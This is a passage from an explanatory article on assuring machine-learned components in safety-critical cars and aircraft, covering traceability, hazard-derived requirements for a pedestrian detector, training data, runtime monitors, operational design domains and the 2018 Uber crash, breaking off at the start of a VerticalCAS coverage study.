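# Assuring Machine-Learned Components in Safety-Critical Systems That Depend on Very Large, Changing Datasets

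## What assurance means and why learned components are hard to assure

Cars, aircraft and medical devices increasingly contain learned components, which are parts whose input-output behaviour comes from fitting a mathematical model to data. In older designs, programmers wrote rules for that behaviour. The model is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose numerical settings, called weights, stay fixed once the product is in service. Such a component may find pedestrians in a camera image or mark a suspected tumour on a scan. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the latest standards for aircraft collision avoidance use risk models developed through machine learning in place of an algorithm that engineers had designed around scenarios.

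When a learned component can contribute to a death, its maker has to justify putting it into service. Engineers developed their methods for doing this for code that people write and other people read. Those methods are hard to apply when the component's behaviour comes from a dataset that keeps changing and is too large for anyone to read.

In a hypothetical example, a carmaker fits its cars with a camera-based pedestrian detector for emergency braking. The detector is a neural network that takes one video frame at a time and outputs a box around each person it finds. Hand-written software then decides whether to brake.

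### Assurance, certification and neighbouring words

Assurance means producing and presenting evidence that justifies confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO's general vocabulary standard, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance more broadly, to cover properties other than safety, as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Assurance therefore always concerns a claim, which ISO defines as a true-or-false statement that limits the value of a well-defined property, with limits on the uncertainty, for a stated period and under stated conditions. The statement "The detector is safe" is too vague to qualify. One that does qualify is "On dry urban roads in daylight, until the next software release, the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, with 95% confidence", though that miss rate may still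 be unacceptable.

Certification is formal acceptance by an authority or independent body that a product or process meets stated requirements. Assurance should supply the reasons for that decision, but certification can be granted without adequate assurance. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that when the only requirement is for the evidence to satisfy a standard, nobody has to write down the argument connecting that evidence to safety. A generic standard may then give too little scrutiny to whatever makes a particular system dangerous, without anyone noticing. The paper proposes an explicit safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a given use.

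A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some external conditions. For the invented car, one hazard is closing on a pedestrian with no braking command. The hazard exists even if the pedestrian steps back onto the kerb and nobody gets hurt. Another is braking hard on a fast road with nobody ahead, because the driver behind may not stop in time.

Reliability and accuracy are different from safety. ISO places reliability under dependability, the ability to perform as and when required, and notes that failures often, but not always, lead to dangerous conditions. A detector that switches itself off twice a day with a clear warning is unreliable but may be fairly safe. A detector that does exactly what its specification demands can still be dangerous if the specification omits people in wheelchairs. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning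 for Autonomous Systems*, make the same distinction, saying that a safety claim has meaning only relative to the system around the component, the component's role in that system, the environment and the hazards present.

Accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct, does not measure how dangerous the errors are. Suppose a pedestrian detector is right on 99.9% of frames. At 30 frames a second, an hour of driving produces 108,000 frames, so 108 of them are wrong. If the errors are isolated, the next frame corrects each one after a thirtieth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels less than half a metre. If all 108 errors occur in a row while a pedestrian stands ahead, the accuracy is the same, but the car travels 50 metres in 3.6 seconds without detecting the pedestrian.

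"Trustworthy" is a broader word than any of these. A European Union Aviation Safety Agency paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA (2026)) groups four themes under trustworthiness: assurance including data management, transparency and explainability, human oversight, and ethics with societal acceptance. A system could have excellent assurance evidence and still treat people unfairly. The FAA avoids speaking of trust in AI because, in its view, human-centred language blurs who is responsible. It assigns that responsibility to the designer.

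### Conventional safety engineering in brief

In the conventional process, engineers first list the hazards, which are the states in which the system could do harm. They then identify what could cause each one and judge how bad the outcome would be. They use this analysis to derive safety requirements, which are checkable statements of what the system or a component must do or avoid to keep risk acceptable.

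The severity of the hazard determines how much evidence the component needs. In aviation, the FAA recognises five design assurance levels, which correspond to five classes of hazard: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect. Level A is the most demanding. Other industries have their own scales, and the general term for a grade is integrity level. ISO defines an integrity level as a degree of confidence that the system meets a particular claim, as distinct from the likelihood that it does. So two components could be equally likely to work while only one has enough evidence for a high level.

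DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets more objectives for higher assurance levels. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, counted 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B and 63 at Level C (Level E has none). In his preliminary sort of the Level A objectives, 21 directly concern whether the finished software is correct, 36 (about half) concern how much confidence one may have in that correctness, and 14 set the context.

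The backbone of the process is traceability. As Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* sets out, each system requirement that software will implement must lead down to high-level software requirements, from there to low-level ones, and from those to source code. Engineers must also show the links running upwards from the code. Take the hand-written braking software in the invented car:

- The system requirement is that the car brakes fully when a collision is imminent.
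- The low-level requirement is that the program requests 100% brake pressure whenever the collision flag is on.
- One line of code does this, and one test switches the flag on and reads the pressure.

A reviewer can trace a requirement to the line of code that implements it, or trace a line back to the requirement that explains why it is there. If a line does not trace to a requirement, either the line is unnecessary or somebody forgot to write the requirement down.

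All this establishes that software is correct, but correct software can still be unsafe if its requirements are wrong. Holloway finds an unstated assumption in DO-178C that correct software will not contribute to unsafe conditions if the system-level safety work was adequate and the right requirements reached the software. Soon after the standard's 2011 edition, he could cite a record of no fatal commercial aircraft accidents attributed to a software error. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, however, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading.

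### How supervised learning produces a component

Most learned components in safety-related products come from supervised learning, which means learning from examples paired with the right answer. In Paterson and colleagues' description, the training set is a list of n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input and each y is its label, the output that a correct component would give. An unknown function f links inputs to labels, and the aim is to find a function h that approximates f. For the pedestrian detector, x is a video frame and y is the set of boxes a human annotator drew around the people in it. A single high-definition frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels in three colours has 6,220,800 values, so developers usually shrink or crop it first.

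Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. If the network gives probability p to the correct answer, a common choice of loss is −ln p. For a frame that contains a pedestrian, the loss is about 0.11 if the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1. Instead of a person choosing each weight, the training program averages the loss over all n examples, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this many times.

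A network can score well on its training examples and badly on everything else, so developers need to measure generalisation, which is performance on inputs not used in training. To do this, they divide their labelled data. With a million labelled frames, the invented carmaker might train on 800,000, keep 100,000 as a validation set for comparing versions and tuning settings during development, and hold back 100,000 as a test set for judging the finished network. It should keep all frames from a journey in the same set, because frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical and a random split would put near-copies of training frames into the test set.

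In software engineering, "validation" means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) point out in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that in machine learning the word means the development team's own frequent checks during training, so a "validated" model may have passed only those checks.

### Where the trace breaks

The chain from requirement to code cannot be completed for the detector. The system requirement is still that the car brakes for pedestrians, so the component is required to find the people in the frame. A low-level requirement would then have to specify which arrangements of pixel values show people. Nobody can write that requirement, which is why the detector uses machine learning.

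The FAA concludes that "those links are broken" for a learned component. The designer cannot derive requirements that directly describe the implementation, or show that the implementation covers the requirements above it. A single weight cannot usefully be matched to a particular requirement, because it takes part in the response to almost every frame. For the same reason, a reviewer cannot trace upward from the weights to find those that serve no requirement.

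The FAA expects ordinary methods to still work, perhaps with adaptation, for the software and hardware that execute the network, but these methods can trace that software and hardware back only to the network's definition. An engineer can therefore show that the car's processor computes the network exactly as trained and still have no evidence that the network detects pedestrians.

Test coverage also stops being useful evidence. In hand-written software, coverage measures which parts of the program the tests have exercised, and a branch that no test has reached is a warning. But every frame sent through a neural network exercises all its neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage, which makes the figure worthless even though it is accurate. Holloway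 had put statement coverage among the objectives that raise confidence without bearing directly on correctness, so losing it removes some of the evidence that separates a high assurance level from a low one.

Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the network's outputs follow the statistical patterns of the training data and are neither random nor unpredictable. When the network's weights are fixed, its errors resemble what ISO calls systematic failures, which recur whenever the same conditions recur. This makes errors easier to reproduce, but it also means that every car in a fleet running the same network has the same weaknesses, so a second car is no safeguard against the first one's mistakes. Repair is also less direct than correcting a faulty line of code. An engineer changes the data and retrains the network, which shifts many weights and can alter behaviour on frames unrelated to the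 fault.

The data, then, largely determine the component's behaviour. EASA holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it, and Paterson and colleagues describe datasets as taking the place of detailed software specifications. The regulators and the industrial engineers agree on this, but they differ more over what should replace the trace. EASA proposes learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process so that the component meets its requirements and generalises well enough. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that a draft industry standard built on similar ideas focuses on the development process when it should focus on evaluating the component that flies. The concern seems fair, since a careful process can still produce a network that performs badly on some inputs.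 But evaluating the finished network also depends on data, so it faces the same difficulties.

### What very large datasets make harder

If the dataset stands in for the specification, engineers need to review it, but a fleet of cars can record more video than people can practically check. Suppose the invented carmaker has 10,000 cars, each recording one hour of video a day at 30 frames a second. The fleet would record 1.08 billion frames a day (10,000 × 3,600 × 30). In high definition, at one byte per colour value and without compression, those frames would fill about 6.7 petabytes (6.7 million gigabytes). Labelling them at one minute a frame would take 18 million person-hours, roughly a year's work for 10,000 people.

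Nobody can inspect all the data. The FAA describes both the properties of training datasets and the model's weights as "often inscrutable to human review". Sampling helps only with common faults. If a camera defect spoils one frame in a million, a day's recording contains about 1,080 spoiled frames. A reviewer who looks at 10,000 randomly chosen frames, which takes about 167 hours, has only a 1% chance of seeing at least one of them.

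Rare conditions also stay rare however much the fleet records. Suppose that one frame in ten million shows a person in a wheelchair crossing an unlit road in heavy rain. That makes 108 frames a day, but a four-second encounter produces 120 frames, so the whole fleet meets the situation only about once a day. Doubling the fleet doubles these encounters along with everything else, so if the carmaker trains on frames as they arrive, the situation still contributes one ten-millionth of the terms in the average loss. A network could fail on every one of those frames and its average loss would barely change. And a fleet that drives only where it never snows will record no snow, however much data it collects. Paterson and colleagues say that a complete set of possible inputs is unattainable for a vision system in the open world. Engineers therefore state an operational design domain, the conditions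 under which the component is designed to work.

The content of the data also changes when new kinds of scooter appear, a supplier alters the camera, or the carmaker starts selling in another country. EASA warns that AI systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context and data quality, and to model updates. The stored dataset also changes by 32.4 billion frames in a 30-day month, while staff correct labels and delete recordings, so a review finished in March describes only the March dataset. Even unlimited labelling staff would not solve this problem, because they could label only what the fleet had already encountered.

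### What volume does help with

More data makes estimates for common conditions more precise. If the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in daylight, a test on 10,000 independent encounters measures that rate with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. A test on a million encounters, a hundred times as many, reduces the standard error tenfold, to about 0.01 points. The encounters also need correct labels and have to resemble the driving that the claim is about. Collecting more data doesn't correct a mistake that all the annotators make.

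The FAA sees data from a fleet in service as a way to find deficiencies quickly and judge how urgently to correct them. It also describes clustering, in which software groups similar records so that analysts can study each group separately and spot outliers or unexpected scenarios.

That matters most for rare cases. Over a year, the invented fleet would meet the wheelchair user in the rain about 330 times, among 394 billion frames. Labelling every frame of those encounters would take around 660 person-hours, a modest amount of work for a carmaker. A large volume of data turns a shortage of examples into a search problem, and the search may well succeed for conditions that stand out or that somebody has thought to look for. It is much less dependable for a pedestrian whom the detector missed in an ordinary street, because unless another sensor or a driver's sudden braking marks the moment,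 the recording looks like one of an empty road.

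## Turning a hazard into requirements on a learned component

Engineers can specify how often a detector may miss a person, for which people, in which conditions and for how many frames in a row, even though nobody can specify which pixel values show a person. They derive these limits from the hazard, which for the invented car is closing on a pedestrian with no braking command.

### From the hazard to the detector

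The system safety requirement combines a stopping distance with a tolerable failure rate. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and can brake at 7 m/s². It needs 13.8 metres to stop. If the software and brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car covers another 4.2 metres, so the braking command has to come while the pedestrian is at least 18 metres away.

The carmaker must also decide how often the system may fail to do this. For example, it might accept one failure in 10,000 encounters in which a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver does not react. The detector can't use the whole allowance, because the camera, the braking software and the brakes can fail too. If the detector gets half, its misses may prevent a braking command in at most 1 in 20,000 such encounters.

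*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) takes the same steps for an aircraft. A neural network detects no-entry signs in camera images and warns pilots who are taxiing towards a restricted area. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The safety analysis allocates part of that probability to signs the network misses, then adjusts for the number of signs on a flight to set a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the learned component. The failure is minor partly because the pilots are also looking for the signs. By the same reasoning, a pedestrian detector that backs up an attentive driver can have a looser limit than an identical detector in a driverless car.

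In conventional aircraft development, engineers allocate failure probabilities only to hardware and assign software an assurance level instead. Pai expects that regulators will require both for learned components.

The other hazard, hard braking with nobody ahead, needs its own limit, because a detector that reported a pedestrian in every frame would satisfy a limit on misses. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) calls this hazard "braking for ghosts". It uses AMLAS, a published method for arguing the safety of learned components, to build a safety case for a pedestrian-braking system that runs only in simulation. It divides the requirements on the network into performance requirements and requirements for robustness to variation in the inputs. The performance requirements include 93% accuracy within 80 metres, at most 7% misses within 50 metres, and a limit on misses over sequences of five frames.

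### Frames and encounters

The sequence limit is there because a car does not hit somebody over one bad frame. In the invented car, the last ten frames before braking must begin take a third of a second, during which the car closes from about 23 metres to 18. Suppose that one detection in those ten frames is enough to trigger braking, so that a missed encounter means ten misses in a row. If the detector misses a pedestrian in any one frame with probability 0.1, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing the encounter is

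0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰

or one in ten billion. The limit was 1 in 20,000, so this detector looks 500,000 times better than it needs to be.

Now suppose that the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in every frame, perhaps because of what they are wearing, and misses each of the others in one frame out of eleven. Its miss rate per frame is the same as before:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1/11 = 0.1

But it misses at least 1% of encounters, which is 200 times the limit and 100 million times the figure calculated by assuming independence. The two detectors cannot be distinguished by a test that only counts frames.

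The second detector is more realistic. A network with fixed weights repeats its errors, so for Pai its "probability of failure" can only describe how often it meets inputs it gets wrong. This is the sum of Pr(x) over every such input x, where Pr(x) is the probability of meeting x in operation. Two consecutive frames show the same person in the same coat under the same street lamp, so a network that gets one wrong will probably get the next one wrong too.

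How strongly misses in successive frames are correlated depends on what causes them. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception in automated driving, accounts for this with a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of a dangerous sequence using the probabilities of single-frame errors. Engineers may need a different expression for each condition. For example, when rain or snow disturbs the measured position of an object, they can treat the errors in successive frames as independent, given that it is raining or snowing. That assumption would be hard to defend for a pedestrian in dark clothes at night.

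The software between the detector and the brakes determines which sequence of misses is dangerous. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped one. The tracking software drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash, so the sequence to prevent is 14 consecutive misses. In Pai's aircraft, the software looks at 12 images and confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection, in any order. If misses were independent and the software needed only one detection, the network could miss the sign in 49% of images and still meet the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If it needed seven, the network could miss the sign in only about 8%. However, requiring only one detection would let a single false detection raise an alert, so the choice of threshold is a tradeoff between missed signs and false alerts.

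The requirement on the hypothetical detector should therefore limit missed encounters and define exactly which run of misses counts as a missed encounter. The limit should also apply separately to each relevant group of people. If wheelchair users made up 1 in 100,000 encounters, a detector could miss all of them and use only a fifth of the overall allowance. The limit should also apply separately to each relevant condition, because otherwise good results in daylight will offset bad ones on wet nights.

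### From the detector to data and monitors

With the limits on the detector settled, engineers can work down to the data and to the runtime monitor, the mechanism that watches the detector in operation and triggers a safe response when the car should not trust it. For the invented car, the chain might look like this:

| Level | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| System | At up to 50 km/h, command full braking at least 18 metres before a pedestrian in the car's path, in all but 1 in 10,000 encounters. |
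| Detector: performance | Miss a pedestrian in all of the last ten frames before that point in at most 1 in 20,000 encounters, for each listed group and condition. |
| Detector: robustness | Stay within the same limit with drops on the lens, with low sun, or with half of the person hidden. |
| Data | Include a stated number of separate encounters for each group in each condition, with a label on every visible person. |
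| Monitor | Tell the driver within half a second that automatic braking is unavailable when images are darker than any in the data. |

The data requirement is stated in encounters, not frames, because 120 frames of one person crossing the road still show only one person. It must also define who is a pedestrian, because if annotators leave out people on scooters, the network learns to leave them out too.

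The table is laid out like a requirements trace for conventional software, but its link from the detector limit to the training data is much weaker than the others. Developers can calculate the detector limit from the system limit, but no formula tells them how many wheelchair users the training data must contain to achieve "1 in 20,000". They choose a number, train the network, measure the result and revise. The monitor requirement has a similar weakness, since the detector can miss a person even in a bright, sharp image.

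### Whether training data can be the requirements

In conventional software, programmers follow low-level requirements that specify how to meet the high-level ones. Nobody writes low-level requirements for a learned component, so Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, treat its training data as an abstract form of them. They add that if developers could specify the component's exact behaviour, machine learning would arguably be the wrong choice for a safety-related task.

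DO-178C, the airborne software standard, lists seven properties that low-level requirements should have, including accuracy, traceability and compliance with the high-level requirements. Banks and Ashmore translate these into nine areas in which developers need confidence in their data. The questions below apply those nine areas to the pedestrian detector.

| Area of confidence | Question about the pedestrian data |
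|---|---|
| Intent of the high-level requirements | Do the labels mark the people for whom the car should brake? |
| Absence of bias | Do the recordings favour certain districts, seasons or kinds of people? |
| Sufficiency | Are there enough encounters, and are they varied enough? |
| Correct syntax and semantics | Are the files well formed, and do the boxes contain people? |
| Normal and robustness behaviour | Do the data include dirty lenses and camera faults? |
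| Self-consistency | Do similar figures always get the same label? |
| Conformity to standards | Did the team follow its rules for recording and labelling? |
| Compatibility with the target computer | Do the images match what the car's computer will process? |
| Verifiability | Can a reviewer check all this? |

One example is a fictional drone that has to detect when it has landed on rough ground. A network uses acceleration, height and airspeed readings to classify the drone's state as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. In wet conditions, a very smooth landing may produce readings similar to those in flight, because the accelerations are small and stray reflections cause errors in the laser altimeter. The data then contain nearly identical inputs with contradictory labels. Collecting more data from such landings would not help, so the designers may have to add a sensor.

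There is a strong case against treating data as requirements. If the dataset is the specification, a detector that misses wheelchair users because the dataset has none still meets the specification, and reproducing a labelling mistake counts as correct behaviour. Test data from the same recordings have the same gaps, so testing would not reveal the problem. The specification could also change every day without anyone deciding that it should, because the invented fleet keeps adding recordings.

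Banks and Ashmore's scheme withstands these objections because it keeps a written high-level requirement above the data, and the first of the nine areas is whether the data reflect the intent of that requirement. The drone also shows why the written requirement has to come first. Banks and Ashmore would train it to cope with one failed input, such as an altimeter reading of 100 feet when every other sensor indicates a landing, but they consider it unreasonable to expect it to cope with three simultaneous failures. Somebody has to decide this before generating the examples, and nobody can infer the decision from the examples afterwards. So engineers need to state what the component must achieve, for whom and in what conditions, without reference to any dataset. Below that level, Banks and Ashmore are right that the data replace low-level requirements.

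Their claim that the nine areas are necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, is less secure. They support it by mapping each of the seven conventional properties to at least one area. This shows that the areas cover the properties, but not that every area is needed. In their mapping, the area on bias serves only algorithmic correctness, which two other areas also serve, so on this argument alone a developer could drop it. Dropping it would be a bad idea, and the list is more useful as a checklist than as a derivation.

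### What practitioners say about writing these requirements

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people about their experience in real projects. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Eight participants came from five companies, in fields including cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras, and two were academics with industrial experience. The researchers identified 17 challenges in six groups: unexplained model decisions, missing conditions for runtime checks, missing guidelines for selecting data, the computing overhead of monitors, an unclear design domain, and unsuitable safety standards.

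Six interviewees described a lack of requirements on the variety of data, or of criteria for when a dataset is complete. One, a function developer and test engineer for automated driving, asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Another was told to collect data in varying weather but did not know what that meant. A third pointed out that ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but only processes for software. Pai describes the same division in aviation. It leaves developers with no accepted way to specify a figure like 1 in 20,000 for software.

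Monitors were no easier to specify. Five interviewees had trouble defining metrics for them, and it was unclear how a network's confidence score related to whether its answer was correct. One interviewee objected that companies were shifting all responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the two, which would also put requirements on the training data.

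Ten interviews can show that a problem exists and what it looks like from inside a project, but not how common it is. Even if the ten people had been a random sample, a problem reported by six of them could affect anywhere from about 26% to 88% of all practitioners, at 95% confidence. The sample was not random, because the researchers sought out varied roles and relied on company contacts to suggest people. The list of 17 may well be incomplete, since a problem that affects one practitioner in five has about an 11% chance of affecting none of ten people chosen at random. The causal claims call for even more caution. The study names suppliers' secrecy as a cause of opaque models, but its quotations on this come from a single interviewee, who also called the network a black box in itself.

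In 2024 the team published an extension based on the same interviews. They related the challenges to decisions about system architecture and asked six people from another research project to rate the conclusions. All six agreed that research should find better ways to specify variety and completeness, but only three agreed with dividing safety requirements between model and monitor. The other three were neutral. Six ratings from people who already work on requirements add little to the original evidence, but researchers still make the same complaint. In *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025) describe a lack of concrete guidance on turning high-level aims into structured requirements.

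### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The car would therefore have met a requirement to detect any object at 100 metres.

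In the frames that followed, the system classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again. It kept switching until it classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, then changed the classification twice more. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and started predicting its path afresh. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and it expected vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. So for more than four seconds, its record of her steady movement across the road was split into fragments that it never combined.

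The software also had no provision for people who cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one. Better training data might have made the classification more stable, but it could not have changed the rule that erased her movement history, because that rule was a design decision.

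The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber had designed it to do so out of concern about false alarms. By then, the system could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its design did not allow hard braking only to reduce the severity of an impact. Uber had relied on the operator in the driver's seat to deal with the hazard of the car braking for objects that weren't there.

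The operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB names her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it lists Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor. The missing requirement was therefore one of several failures, and other layers of protection could have compensated for it.

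The case is hard because Uber already knew that pedestrians jaywalk. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and their training covered it. The company didn't need more data to learn this, but somebody still needed to turn it into a requirement on the software.

Uber later changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's history when its classification changed. The company replayed the crash data through a September 2018 version and reported that this version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. Uber ran the simulation itself. The new version also contained other changes, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the added requirement.

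## Defining the operating conditions and covering them

The limits on the pedestrian detector apply "for each listed group and condition", so someone has to list the conditions. Engineers need separate lists for the car and the detector, because the car drives through rain but the detector only receives images of it.

### The system's domain and the component's

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues) defines a system's operational domain as a specification of all foreseeable conditions in which the product should fulfil its missions. Engineers allocate this domain to the layers of the design, just as they allocate requirements, and each layer's share is its operational design domain (ODD). An ODD consists of parameters, their permitted values and, where relevant, how often those values occur.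 Carmakers also use "ODD" for the whole vehicle, whereas EASA uses "operational domain" for the system and "ODD" for the learned component.

Suppose the invented car has to work in light rain. Rain is a condition of the system and can be measured in millimetres per hour. The detector receives only a camera frame, in which drops on the glass blur some areas, spray lowers the contrast and wet asphalt reflects the headlamps. Its ODD therefore needs ranges for image properties. Kaakai and colleagues name brightness, contrast and blur as parameters for optical sensors. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating weather into contrast and brightness for a camera used to find runways.

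The translation is not one-to-one. Fog, a dirty lens and low sun also reduce contrast, so a frame can fall outside the detector's ODD on a dry day. Light rain may leave a frame inside the ODD at noon but not at night. Engineers still need both descriptions, because software can measure contrast in every frame, but recording crews have to schedule drives by conditions such as rain.

A component's ODD can also be narrower or wider than the conditions its system meets. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, a learned component for takeoff has to handle speeds up to Mach 0.4 (0.4 times the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few recordings of takeoffs below sea level to train on, so the designers start the model's ODD at sea level. Another part of the aircraft then has to handle takeoffs from airports below sea level. Heavy cargo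 aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 on takeoff, so either the designers meant to exclude them or the speed range is wrong.

A component's limits can also restrict the system that uses it. Cappi and colleagues describe a landing approach with six ranges, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point and a sideways angle of at most 4 degrees. Their detector would struggle to pick the right runway from a parallel pair, so they exclude approaches that could fit more than one runway. The designers of the aircraft system must accept this limit or change the architecture.

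Once engineers have defined the ranges, they can check data against them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) does this for the landing images that Cappi and colleagues use. Of the 12,212 training images, 7,868 (about 64%) lie within the approach ranges, and the researchers removed the rest before training.

### Expert lists and recorded data

Experts traditionally write the operational design domain (ODD) before anyone collects data. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, set out such a process and apply it to an experimental collision-avoidance system. They start from a description of how pilots will use the system, list its operating conditions in a table, and mark each one as included or excluded. They then convert the conditions into ranges for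 the learned component's inputs. One input is the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, because advice to climb or descend depends on that difference and not on absolute altitude. If each aircraft can climb or descend at 5,000 feet a minute, two aircraft moving toward each other can close a gap of 10,000 feet in 60 seconds, so the range for this input is ±10,000 feet.

The process produced an ODD with 16 attributes for the part of the system that advises turns. An earlier ODD for the same task, from the MLEAP research consortium, had six. One of the added attributes is aircraft type, without which the ODD would allow data from helicopters.

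Experts can also write down things that are false. Following earlier research, the ODD sets the pilot's reaction time to zero seconds. Taken literally, this excludes every real pilot. The table format also cannot express that one range applies only when another parameter has a certain value.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, go the other way and draw the ODD around conditions that somebody has already recorded. Each recorded condition i gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. The affinity of a new condition x combines all N of them:

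α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If three recorded conditions near x contribute 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, and the others almost nothing, the affinity is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. The condition x counts as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of genuine conditions, such as 10%. This limit holds if future conditions come from the same source as the recorded ones.

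A simpler boundary is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every recorded point, but it includes gaps where there are no data. In a test on points from a region that the researchers had deliberately excluded, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7%. Their method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after they supplied examples from the region as counterexamples.

They also compared data-derived ODDs with known parameter ranges for two collision-avoidance networks, using 622,110 recorded conditions for the vertical network and 385,925 for the horizontal. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted lay within the known ranges, compared with 79% (vertical) and 74% (horizontal) of all test conditions. But at the 10% setting, the method accepted only 59% of the conditions within the vertical network's ranges and 46% of those within the horizontal network's, because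 the recordings did not cover large parts of those ranges.

A boundary drawn from data therefore marks the conditions in which a system has operated. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that it includes any unsafe conditions in the recordings and leaves out valid conditions that nobody recorded. For the invented fleet, such an ODD would rightly leave out snow, but it would include any speeding that the cars recorded. A dataset will also nearly always cover an ODD drawn from it, so that coverage would be worthless as evidence.

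Christensen and colleagues offer the method as support for ODDs defined by experts. Werner and colleagues, an overlapping group at the same institute, would use existing datasets to discover new attributes but not to generate the ODD. They also find it unclear whether EASA would accept an ODD derived from data. It is sensible for experts to set the ranges and then check them against recordings. For example, if a cargo aircraft is recorded taking off at Mach 0.45, the experts should reconsider the limit of 0.4.

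### Why combinations multiply

A dataset is complete to the degree that it contains examples of every relevant condition in the ODD. To measure this, engineers cut each parameter's range into smaller ranges, called bins. A cell is one combination of bins, with one bin from each parameter, such as "light rain, dusk, 20 to 25 metres away". Coverage is then a ratio:

coverage = required cells that contain at least one example ÷ all required cells

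Multiplying the numbers of bins for all the parameters gives the number of cells. Four levels of light, five kinds of weather and eight distances make 4 × 5 × 8 = 160 cells. Ten parameters with ten bins each make ten billion. The hypothetical fleet records 1.08 billion frames a day, so it would need more than nine days to fill those cells even if every frame fell into a different one. With two more ten-bin parameters, it would need about two and a half years. Real frames are concentrated in the cells for ordinary conditions, so the fleet would never fill them all.

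Checking each parameter separately does not reveal missing combinations. With ten parameters of ten bins each, ten well-chosen frames could include every bin and still cover only ten of the ten billion combinations.

A compromise is to require the dataset to cover every pair of bins from different parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 100 combinations, so the dataset must cover only 4,500 combinations. But it could then contain wheelchair users in heavy rain, wheelchair users on unlit roads, and unlit roads in heavy rain, but no wheelchair user on an unlit road in heavy rain.

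### The VerticalCAS study

EASA's proposed guidance expects test data to cover the whole ODD but doesn't prescribe how to show it. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a five-step method in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026). They try it on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, using 1.97 million rows of data from simulations they had run for other purposes.

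In the method's first step, engineers merge parameters that describe similar things, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, after checking that merging them doesn't hide a dangerous difference. VerticalCAS has only five parameters, so the researchers skipped this step.

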